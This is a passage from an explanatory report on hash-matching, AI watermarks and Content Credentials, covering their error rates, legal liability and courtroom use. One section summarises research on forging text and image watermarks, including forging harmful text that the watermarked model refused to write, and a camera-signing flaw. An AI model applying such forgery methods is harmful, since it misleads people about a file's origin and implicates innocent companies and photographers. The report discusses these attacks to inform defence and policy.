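P = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸

Here C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 64 bits differ. The chance of a false match is about one in 100 million per comparison, but a platform compares every upload with every entry on the list. With 100 million uploads and a list of 1 million hashes, it makes 10¹⁴ comparisons and gets about a million false matches, or one for every hundred uploads.

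If the platform allowed only 5 differing bits, it would expect about 45 false matches but would miss more altered copies. Suppose that 10,000 of the uploads are copies of listed images, all within 10 bits of the original but only 8,000 within 5. The 10-bit limit finds every copy, but about 99% of its matches are wrong. The 5-bit limit misses 2,000 copies, but fewer than 1% of its matches are wrong. Engineers call the share of matches that are correct "precision" and the share of real copies found "recall".

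Real hashes are not random, because many photographs have a face in the middle or a pale sky at the top. Some unrelated pictures therefore have similar hashes, and the formula can understate the errors. Longer hashes make accidental matches much rarer. The error rate also depends on the threshold and on whether a person checks the matches before the platform acts.

Apple published one of the few large tests of hash-matching. In 2021 it used its 96-bit function, NeuralHash, to compare 100 million ordinary photographs with a list of known child abuse images, and found three false matches. It planned to review an account only after about 30 matches, so an accidental accusation would have been very unlikely.

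Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from the iPhone's software and made a deliberate collision, a patch of grey noise with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. A developer also found two pairs of different photographs with matching hashes in ImageNet, a standard research collection of more than a million pictures. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that its servers would check every match with a second, private hash function. The second check would have made an attack harder, but an attacker who beat both checks could have filled somebody's account with harmless pictures that the system treated as abuse images.

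For PhotoDNA, the function that most large platforms use, the European Commission has cited a false-match rate of at most one in 50 billion. If that figure applies to each comparison, the 10¹⁴ comparisons above could still produce up to 2,000 false matches. The error rate in practice can look much higher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted that LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA, reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known material, and that manual review confirmed only 31 of them. The sample is tiny, and some of the other 44 may have matched an entry that should not have been on the list, an error that a better hash function would not fix.

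### Who decides what goes on the lists?

Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, software for making hashes, in 2009. The lists of hashes come from other organisations, which differ in whether anyone looks at an image before adding its hash.

| List | What it covers | Who chooses the entries | Does anyone view the image first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit | Child sexual abuse material | NCMEC's analysts | Yes |
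| NCMEC's Take It Down service | Intimate images of people taken before they were 18 | The person in the image | No |
| StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL | Intimate images of adults | The person in the image | No |

An outside audit commissioned by NCMEC confirmed that 99.99% of the files behind its main list were child abuse material. StopNCII cannot offer that assurance because people hash images on their own devices and the images never leave them, as SWGfL's chief executive explained in an announcement by Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator. Few victims would want to send such an image to strangers, so the design is sensible. But somebody could submit the hash of a lawful news photograph, and nobody would notice until a platform found a match and looked at the image.

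### When does a match count as knowledge?

Online services in the United States must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they obtain "actual knowledge" of it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law does not require any provider to search for such material.

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025), also known as *Doe v. X Corp.*, is the leading case on the legal consequences of that knowledge. Two boys alleged that a trafficker had blackmailed them into making sexual images, one when he was 13, and that a video of the images later appeared on Twitter, now X. One boy and his mother reported it, but Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no breach of its policies. Twitter removed the posts nine days after the first report, and only after the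 Department of Homeland Security had intervened. By then they had drawn more than 150,000 views.

The judges held that Section 230 barred every claim based on Twitter's failure to take the video down, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. It did not bar the claim that Twitter had reported the video to NCMEC too late, since a company can send a report without monitoring or removing anything. A claim that Twitter had made abuse material too difficult to report also survived.

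Both sides of the argument over Section 230 dislike the ruling. NCMEC (2026) told the Supreme Court that the ruling would make it harder to get platforms to cooperate fully. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, argues that reporting cannot be separated from publishing and that every plaintiff will now complain about a deficient reporting system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to NCOSE's *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, an article by the boys' lawyers.

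The evidence of knowledge in *Doe* was Twitter's own message that it had reviewed the posts, so the judges did not have to decide whether an automated match would be enough. The answer should depend on the match. If a file is identical to one that NCMEC's analysts have confirmed, a company that ignores the match could hardly deny knowing what it has. A loose perceptual match with a hash that nobody has checked is only grounds for suspicion, and knowledge would probably begin when an employee opens the file. Because the duty begins only with knowledge, a company has a reason not to compare its files with the list at all.

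### The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when the person shown, or somebody authorised to act for them, requests it. The signed request must identify the image and include information to help the platform find it, along with a good-faith statement that it was published without consent. Within 48 hours of receiving the request, the platform must remove the image and make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

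The Act does not define "identical". If it means identical bits, a cryptographic hash would find every copy the law covers, and anyone could escape by cropping the picture or saving it again. A platform that already uses perceptual hashes would find that reading awkward to defend. "Known" is also unclear. A platform might argue that it need only remove copies it has already noticed, but then the duty to "identify" copies would have almost no effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, takes the broader view in its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* that victims do not need to report the duplicates and platforms have to find them within the same 48 hours.

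The Act doesn't expressly require a platform to block a removed image from being uploaded again. In its letter, the FTC only asks companies to "consider" using hashes to prevent this, and to consider sharing those hashes with NCMEC or StopNCII. If someone posts the image again a month later, the victim may have to file another request.

The Act gives platforms good reason to remove too much. It protects them from liability if they take down a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Wrongly ignoring a request, however, can cost a platform $53,088. A small company with two days to decide will probably remove the image without investigating.

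Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, so a victim cannot sue a platform under the Act. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, then opened a complaints website in May. It later sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered "nudify" tools and appeared to have no process for removal requests. It does not seem to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

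A visible label could also matter to the Act's criminal offence, which covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from a real one. Someone who posted a fake nude with a prominent AI notice could argue that the offence did not cover it. Cropping the notice out before posting would remove that argument.

### Ofcom's matching rules

Since 30 September 2026, Britain's codes have recommended that certain services compare uploads with a list of known intimate images, without waiting for a victim to contact each platform. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the measure covers a service at high risk of intimate image abuse if it mainly hosts pornography, has more than 700,000 monthly British users, or stores and shares files. It covers large services even at medium risk. It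 applies only to content that users share publicly.

A covered service should check existing content as well as new uploads, and should normally use perceptual hashes. Ofcom allows cryptographic hashes for video if the hash list does not support perceptual ones. This is a serious weakness because re-encoding a video is enough to prevent an exact match.

For unchecked lists like StopNCII's, Ofcom requires a review of the first match. If an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should treat the content as suspected illegal material and assess it. After that, the platform may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. If it loosens the matching threshold, the next match counts as a first match again, because the looser threshold may catch different pictures.

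A platform that finds a wrong entry in the hash list should try to have it removed. An innocent picture that is merely similar to a listed one does not prove that the entry is wrong. Unless the picture's hash matches the listed hash exactly, the platform needs other grounds for believing that the entry is a mistake.

Ofcom sets no maximum error rate. Each platform has to balance precision against recall for itself, review the balance at least every six months, and keep a written record of its reasons. A platform whose threshold is so strict that it finds almost nothing will therefore have a record of that choice. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) calls for more human review when a platform favours recall or uses unverified hashes. It also tells platforms to examine illegal images the system missed, which they may learn about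 from user reports.

The codes are not compulsory, but a company that does not use hash-matching must prove its own methods are equally effective. The maximum fine is 10% of global revenue. By late October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked British visitors.

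Ofcom's earlier campaign against child abuse images had similar results. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) records that 1Fichier, Gofile and Pixeldrain introduced perceptual matching after the regulator raised concerns, while other services became unavailable in Britain. A service that withdraws protects British users from seeing the images there, but does little for a British victim whose pictures remain visible outside Britain.

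### Content that no shared list covers

A false confession is not an intimate image, so neither the American Act nor the British measure would help the woman in the example, and StopNCII would not list the confession. Courts in the EU can partly fill this gap. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove posts identical to one the court has found unlawful. The order can also cover equivalent posts if the platform can find them without making a legal assessment. A court that found the confession defamatory could therefore make the platform search for copies.

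The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court went further in March 2025, in a case about deepfake advertisements that used the face of a well-known German doctor. It held that Meta, once notified of one unlawful video, had to remove near-identical ones without a separate notice, including copies with a different size, crop or colour filter. Perceptual hashes could find many such copies. Under that ruling, the woman's first complaint could make the platform responsible for later copies.

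### Can a company be liable for choosing not to scan?

In 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photographs before they reached iCloud. It delayed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. Two abuse survivors, known as Amy and Jessica, sued in 2024 on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 people whose images allegedly circulated on iCloud. They initially sought about $1.2 billion, and as much as $32.8 billion in later filings, according to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*.

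The plaintiffs argued that iCloud was a defective product because it had no detection system. Judge Wise of the Northern District of California dismissed the case for good on 13 July 2026. According to the reasoning Goldman quotes in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, any tool that detects abuse images has to review users' files, so a duty to install one would treat Apple as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids. The ruling contrasted this with Twitter's reporting form, which Twitter could improve without touching anyone's posts. Apple also had not breached the duty to report to NCMEC, because it had never identified the images.

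Apple's general awareness that people used iCloud for abuse images made no difference. The judge was clearly unhappy with this result. She urged legislators to pass a law if they wanted companies to scan, writing that "there is no law that obligates companies to proactively do so".

West Virginia is trying the same argument under state law. Its attorney general, John McCuskey, sued Apple in February 2026, alleging that the company's design choices "recklessly and foreseeably enabled" the abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026) reports that the state wants punitive damages and an order requiring Apple to install effective detection. Douglas, writing for West Virginia Public Broadcasting, quotes McCuskey welcoming a ruling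 that keeps the case in state court. State courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of Section 230, but the section applies there too, and Judge Wise held that it forbids something very close to an order to scan.

The complaint relies partly on how few reports Apple made to NCMEC in 2023, only 267 according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop ‘child porn’*. Google made well over a million. The difference is weak evidence of how much abuse material each company stores, because a company that does not search for it finds almost nothing to report.

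### The case against compulsory scanning

Critics of Apple's plan feared what the system could be used for later, not that matching would reveal ordinary photographs, since Apple learns nothing from a file that doesn't match. Users can't read a hash list, so they could not tell whether a government had added pictures of a protest or a banned book. Apple promised to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. That would have protected users from one corrupted list, but not from a law ordering Apple to use a different one.

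Encryption makes the problem harder because a provider cannot scan files on its servers if only the user holds the key. The check has to run on the user's own device. Apple later argued, according to MacRumors, that such a tool would give data thieves new weaknesses to attack. Goldman adds that governments might exploit them too. Errors also do more harm in private storage, where a false match can lead to a police investigation over a family photograph. The Imperial College researchers estimated that thresholds wide enough to make evasion difficult would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

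In the United States, a law that forced companies to scan might also put convictions at risk, because defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and needed a warrant.

Survivors have a strong answer to some of these points. Strangers keep exchanging pictures of their abuse, matching can find exact copies with very few errors, and several large companies already scan the files they store. Judge Wise called the children "collateral damage" of the current law.

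The privacy objections are weak against matching public posts, which anyone can already see, and Ofcom's measures are limited to those. They are strongest against scanning on people's own devices. Stored files that the provider can already read fall in between. A duty to match those files against a verified list, with human review before any report, seems justified, and it would not require scanning on people's phones. Some offenders would move to encrypted storage, but many people who share these images use whatever service is convenient.

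## Who answers when a signal is false or forged?

A false hash match can put an innocent person under suspicion, and so can a false signal about where a file came from. In the example, a fake clip without marks harmed the woman it depicted. But when a bystander films a real assault, a mark that doesn't belong on the video could lead viewers to dismiss it as AI-made.

False signals arise when a detector errs by chance, someone copies a mark onto other content, a trusted device signs a false file, or an accurate label misleads viewers.

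### Chance mistakes

The number of texts a detector wrongly flags depends heavily on how many it checks. Suppose a platform checks 10 million texts, 1% of which carry a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of the marked ones. It correctly flags 90,000 texts. If it also flags 1% of the 9.9 million unmarked texts, it wrongly flags 99,000, which is more than it correctly flags. At the stricter threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose, which wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unmarked texts, that number falls to about 300.

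The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of texts with a watermark, d is the share of those that the detector finds, and f is the share of unmarked texts that it flags by mistake. With f at 1%, 48% of the platform's flags are correct. In a class where half the essays came from a chatbot that watermarks its text, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A teacher would therefore have much better grounds than the platform for believing a flag from the same tool.

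Small tests can't show that an error rate is low. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, ran three open-source text detectors on unmarked paraphrases of human writing. Two flagged none of 237 texts, but that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 1.6%, or about 158,000 false accusations in the platform example. The third, an open-source version of SynthID-Text, flagged 10 of 184 texts, or 5.4%. It also missed 24 of 30 freshly marked texts, so it was probably badly tuned and is poor evidence about Google's detector. To show with 95% confidence that a detector errs no more than three times in 100,000, a tester would need about 100,000 unmarked texts with no false flags.

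The same caution applies to images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public checker found a SynthID watermark in none of 200 real images. That is reassuring, but 200 images are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even when a detector is right, a chatbot can report its result incorrectly. In January 2026, the White House posted an altered picture of a protester arrested in Minneapolis, with tears added and her skin darkened, according to Poynter (2026). The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini to check the picture for SynthID. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then described the same picture as "an authentic photograph". In July, Schenk (2026), of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Gemini was mixing up results within a single chat and advised readers to start a new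 chat for each picture. He later reported that the problem had been fixed.

Chatbots also vouch for content they cannot check. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, erased the logo from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, counting refusals as failures. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot tell whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT said so in only 2.5% of the tests. If the woman's employer in the example had asked a chatbot about the false confession, it could easily have told him that the clip was real.

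### Detectors that look for no mark

Many commercial detectors judge a file by its general appearance and do not look for a watermark. In May 2026 NewsGuard tested five of these tools on 15 authentic news photographs, and pictures from the Iran war were among those misjudged. According to PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, ScamAI called six of the 15 fake, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. Overall, 13.3% of the verdicts were wrong. With only 15 photographs, even a tool with a perfect score could still have an error rate of 18%.

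AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy. Its chief executive told NewsGuard that low image quality can contribute to a false positive. That is a serious limitation for war photographs, which often reach viewers as compressed copies.

American consumer law can punish a seller that exaggerates. Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review. The FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Workado had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

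The order protects people who buy detectors but gives nothing to a writer whom the tool wrongly accused. It also depends on what the seller claimed. OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as a detector, so a similar case over ChatGPT's mistaken answers about videos would be much weaker.

### A watermark copied onto innocent content

A forger gets a detector to find a company's watermark in content that the company's system never made. A hateful essay can then seem to come from a well-known chatbot, or a genuine photograph can seem to be AI-made.

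Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, attacked five text watermarking schemes of the favoured-list type and could forge as many texts as they wanted for a one-off cost of under $50. On the main scheme, more than 80% of their forgeries were well written and were identified as watermarked by a detector set to one false positive in 1,000. The attack worked equally well for harmful requests, including ones that the watermarked model always refused. A forger could therefore make a cautious company appear to have written dangerous instructions.

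A text can also carry another company's mark even if nobody forged it. Tamim and Khan point out that traces of a watermark can pass from one model to another trained on its output. They also cite 2025 research that extended forgery to SynthID-Text, the method Anthropic based its own watermark on.

One marked picture can be enough to forge an image watermark. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) transferred marks to other pictures, including a photograph of the moon landing, using an image model unrelated to the one that had made the marked picture. One watermarking method, Gaussian Shading, can also identify the user who generated a picture. In their tests with 100,000 users, the detector attributed forgeries to the innocent user they had targeted as often as it accepted the forged marks. This is a further reason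 not to put users' identities into marks.

The table compares these results with two other experiments. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how the success of text forgery changes when the text also has to be good. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) tested SemBind, an existing defence against image forgery, and the paper's own defence.

| Test | What the attacker had | Forgeries accepted |
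|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues, five text schemes | Queries to the marked model, costing about $42 | 54% to 97%, counting only good text |
| Li and colleagues, one family of text schemes | Queries and the marked model's word scores | 98% to 100%, or 47% to 64% counting only good text |
| Müller and colleagues, Gaussian Shading images | One marked picture and an unrelated model | 95% to 100% at the strongest setting |
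| Müller and colleagues, Tree-Ring images | One marked picture and an unrelated model | 23% to 100% at the strongest setting |
| Wang and colleagues, images with SemBind | One marked picture and the developer's own model | Up to 55% |
| Wang and colleagues, images with their own defence | One marked picture and the developer's own model | Up to 1.8% |

Later tests support the image results. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports that detectors accepted about 95% of forged Tree-Ring marks and all forged Gaussian Shading marks. In *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), a small replication, five of six forgeries passed. The forgeries' raw scores mostly fell between those of unmarked and genuinely marked pictures, but a yes-or-no detector doesn't show this. A developer that keeps the scores has a better chance of spotting a forgery.

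These experiments show that some watermarking schemes are harder to forge than others, though none tried to forge a mark on a closed commercial system such as Google's image watermark. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) also worked from one marked picture. They copied every bit of one watermark and 83% of the bits of two others, but only 61% of the bits of TrustMark, where chance alone would give 50%. They suggest that TrustMark resists copying because its detector takes account of the picture as well as the mark.

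Wang and colleagues build on the same idea by putting a coded summary of the picture's content into the watermark. If the mark appears on a picture that doesn't fit the summary, the detector reports a forgery and identifies the picture from which the forger took the mark. Other defences usually treat a failed forgery as an ordinary unmarked picture, so the developer never learns of the attempt. Wang and colleagues argue that the developer needs this warning because it is the party harmed and the only one able to act. The developer can change its keys or alert platforms, but the forgery also harms the photographer whose genuine picture now looks AI-made, and she would need the warning passed on to her.

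The EU Code expects signatories to test their marks against copying. After these results, a developer that has never done so would find it hard to call its mark reliable.

### A valid signature on a false file

Content Credentials are harder to copy because each signature covers one exact file. But a forger can still get a valid signature on a false statement by fooling the signing device.

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, saying it aimed to protect people and companies from the effects of falsified images. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let him get a signature for a picture the camera had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a problem and suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack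 later got his camera to sign an entirely AI-made picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature, but a camera could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The available checking tools also did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures correctly failed. The German technology site heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites continued to accept the false images.

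Nikon was responsible for the flaw, but after the revocation the makers of the checking tools were in the best position to prevent further harm. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. The revocation also hurt honest customers, because Nikon had to tell them that the credentials on their genuine photographs no longer proved anything.

### The phone company that vouched for the fake Biden

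No regulator seems to have fined anyone for a false Content Credential, but one has punished a company for a false signature on telephone calls. American phone companies sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN standard so the next company knows how far to trust the displayed number. An A rating means the signer knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, while a B rating means it knows the customer but has not verified that link.

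In January 2024, calls imitating President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to CyberScoop, the 9,581 calls displayed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic official who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. She had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of the calls an A rating, according to its settlement with the Federal Communications Commission, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). Lingo relied on past research, 16 years of traffic from its customer, Life Corporation, and Life Corporation's promise to check its own clients' numbers. It did nothing more to check whether those clients were allowed to use Sullivan's number.

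The FCC (2024) explained that the A rating made other phone companies less likely to detect the false number. It first proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million. Lingo also agreed that for three years it would give A ratings only to numbers it had supplied and would verify business customers against documents. The case rested on the incorrect ratings and did not depend on Lingo knowing what the calls contained.

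Steven Kramer, who organised the calls, has been harder to punish. The FCC fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers had argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in the primary, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Five months after the acquittal, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters, after he failed to appear in court, and banned him from organising such calls again. He told reporters that he would not pay the voters or the FCC, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

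Lingo could have honestly given a B rating, which would have described what it knew. Companies that sign Content Credentials can also list a user's claims as "gathered" to avoid vouching for them. If they vouch for a claim they haven't checked, they are in Lingo's position. Nikon's case is different because it had built a check that failed, so it is fairer to judge the company by how carefully it designed the feature and how quickly it responded.

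### A true label that misleads

*Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as 'Made by AI'* (Vasani, The Verge, 2024) reported complaints from photographers whose retouched pictures had received Meta's "Made by AI" label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label on one of his pictures. The AI marker in such a file may be accurate if the software used AI for something. Meta's error was treating a record of one edit as a statement about how the whole picture was made. Meta later changed the label to the vaguer "AI Info" and moved it into a menu for pictures only edited with AI.

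The problem is more serious in news. AFP (2026) gives an example of an authentic image "enhanced" with AI. The widely shared picture, from the Middle East war, shows a Kuwaiti man confronting a kneeling American pilot who has just parachuted from his jet. The pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark. The watermark is correct, but viewers told only that the image is AI-made may conclude that the event never happened, while viewers told nothing may trust details that the software invented. A useful label would have to describe what AI changed, which a watermark alone cannot do.

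People can misread even a plain logo, and so can chatbots. When Chomnalez and Marchl showed Grok a Sora video with its logo intact, the chatbot identified it as a report from "Sora News", which does not exist.

### Who could be liable

| Party | What could make it liable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forger | Deceiving people about a file's origin, through fraud, defamation or, in China, forging a required label | Finding the forger |
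| Signer | Vouching for something it had not checked, or ignoring a known flaw | Few laws outside telephone calls require accurate signatures |
| Body running the trust list | Keeping an issuer on the list after learning that it was unreliable | It usually has no contract with the person harmed |
| Detector's seller | Advertising accuracy that it cannot prove | The law mainly protects buyers, not the people accused |
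| Platform that labels | Stating that a genuine picture is AI-made | The label may be partly true, or too vague to be false |

A forger who puts a company's watermark on a hateful image also deceives people about that company. The company could sue if it can show damage to its business. A photographer has a similar claim if a forger presents her genuine picture as a fake and so damages her reputation for honest work.

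C2PA can remove an unreliable issuer from its trust list, but as a private body it cannot impose a public fine. Its disclaimer about the truth of signed statements would help it in court, but less so if it had ignored a warning that people were using an issuer's certificates to sign fakes. In the EU, the eIDAS Regulation makes companies that provide electronic signature and seal services liable for damage they cause by negligently breaching its rules. That might cover a company issuing certificates for Content Credentials, but probably not the body that keeps the list.

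Section 230 is a weak defence for a platform's own label, because no user wrote it. The platform would answer that it was repeating information in the user's file. That answer works for a notice such as "the file's record names Sora", but it is much less convincing when the platform has turned a record of one edit into "Made by AI". The photographer would still have to prove that viewers took the label as a false statement about her and that it harmed her. "AI Info" is safer for the platform because it is less specific.

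A school, newspaper or competition that acts on a detector's result is often a better target for a legal claim than the company that sold the detector. The institution names the person and decides the consequences, while the seller does not know whose work is being judged. If a newspaper publishes that a photographer faked a picture, it cannot defeat a defamation claim just by blaming the software.

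### What a wrongly accused person can do

An accused person should ask which tool produced the result, what the score was, and how often the tool is wrong on genuine material of the same kind. If the tool looks for a watermark, she should also check the file with the developer's own detector and, if the developer has signed the EU Code, ask for a signed record of the result.

Repeating the test with the same tool helps little because it will usually make the same mistake, so a different kind of detector is better. Suppose a second tool also catches 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and its errors are unrelated to the first tool's. Of the 99,000 people falsely accused in the platform example, only about 990 would fail both tests. In practice, the errors may be related, since both tools may misjudge the same blurry photograph.

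The best answer to a false or forged signal is evidence of how the work was made. A photographer can produce the camera's original file and the frames taken just before and after, and a writer can produce drafts and version history. If someone has copied a watermark onto a photograph, the unmarked original shows that the mark was added later. Creators are better protected if they keep originals and send a copy to someone they trust before publishing, because an original that appears only after the accusation is easier to doubt.

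She may have nobody to send this evidence to. PhotoWorkout complains that photographers cannot appeal a detector's result and rarely choose which detector a competition judge or forum moderator uses.

European law offers some help. Under the Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or show it to fewer people, but a label that does neither probably falls outside that right. Data protection law lets people have inaccurate information about themselves corrected. It also generally lets them contest a fully automated decision with serious effects, such as a dismissal, and ask for a person to review it. That rule doesn't apply if a manager properly considers the evidence before deciding, though this would itself be an improvement for the worker. Most Americans depend on defamation law, their contract, or whatever appeal their school or employer allows.

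### The liar's dividend

Once people know that software can fake a recording, a guilty person can call a genuine one fake and hope to be believed. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Wang and colleagues note that forged marks increase it, because the liar can back up the denial with a detector's result.

Unreliable detectors do the same without any forgery. A liar can run a genuine photograph through several tools and publish only the result that suits him. Using the error rates from NewsGuard's five tools, and assuming that their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one calls a genuine photograph fake is:

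1 − (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.933 × 1 × 1) ≈ 0.55

Those rates come from a tiny sample, but the calculation shows why one published result should carry little weight unless the accuser also discloses the other results.

Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* argues that AI fakes call even authentic material into question. After Border Patrol agents shot the nurse Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a retired general shared an AI-altered picture that showed Pretti holding a gun. Pretti had been holding a phone, and the article reports that several verified videos contradict the picture. Poynter considers the loss of trust in real evidence the greatest long-term danger from AI, worse than the fake images themselves.

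In survey experiments by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, American politicians gained support by falsely dismissing written reports of a scandal as misinformation, but the same denial largely failed against video. Those experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, so denying a real video may work better now.

The law gives little remedy against such a denial. If a politician accuses a named photographer of faking a picture, she can sue for defamation. If he says only that "it's AI", he has accused nobody in particular, and in many countries the claim has to be answered in public debate rather than in court. Other recordings of the same event are the best reply, as they were in Pretti's case. A bystander who made the only recording has to rely on the original file, on any credentials her camera attached, and on how soon she gave a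 copy to someone else.

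## What weight do courts give to a signal, or to a missing one?

A bystander who relies on an original file may have to persuade a court that it is genuine. In the United States, the judge first decides whether the jury may see the file, and the jury then decides how much to believe it. A provenance signal can matter at either stage.

### How a party gets a file admitted

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states copy, the party offering a file must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that party claims. The judge only has to think that a reasonable jury could believe the claim.

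The evidence a party needs depends on the claim. If the woman in the example sues the user for defamation, she needs to show that the clip of the false confession is the one he posted, and her testimony that she saw it on his account would probably be enough. If the user offered the same clip to prove that she committed fraud, he would need evidence that it records a real event. Sworn testimony from someone who claimed to have watched her confess would usually be enough, and the jury would decide whether that witness was lying.

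Since December 2017, a qualified person's written certificate has been able to replace a live witness for some digital evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system produces, such as a platform's log of uploads, if the certificate shows that the system gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a "process of digital identification" confirms the copy. An examiner usually computes cryptographic hashes of the original and the copy and certifies that they match. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the material.

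Matching hashes prove that the copy is unchanged, but they don't show what happened before the examiner computed the first hash. If a phone holds a fake video, the examiner will certify an exact copy of it. The hash in a Content Credentials manifest has the same limit, as the signed picture of a pug flying an aeroplane showed. Thomson Reuters warns of a similar gap for official records, because a fabricated document filed with a government agency can become an official record, and a court may then accept it without a witness.

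### Credentials and watermarks in court

No court seems to have published a ruling that relied on or rejected Content Credentials or an invisible watermark. Lawyers have started to discuss them, and Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* mentions Content Credentials as a way to verify video. For now, the general rules are the best guide.

A signature check should be fairly easy to get admitted, because either side can repeat it and get the same answer, and a certificate under Rule 902(13) could explain how it works. The check would show that a named signer vouched for this exact file, and the parties could then argue about whether the signer was right.

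A watermark result is closer to expert evidence, because it rests on a statistical inference. Rule 702 requires an expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. All of this is harder to show when a developer keeps its detector private, because the opposing party can't test it. The signed results that the EU Code requires would establish which file the detector checked and when, but not how often the detector is wrong.

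In 2024 a Washington State judge excluded a phone video that a defence expert had sharpened with AI, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. Unlike that software, a watermark detector examines evidence without altering it, but a company's proprietary detector could face the same objection in states that require general acceptance.

### The two draft rules on AI evidence

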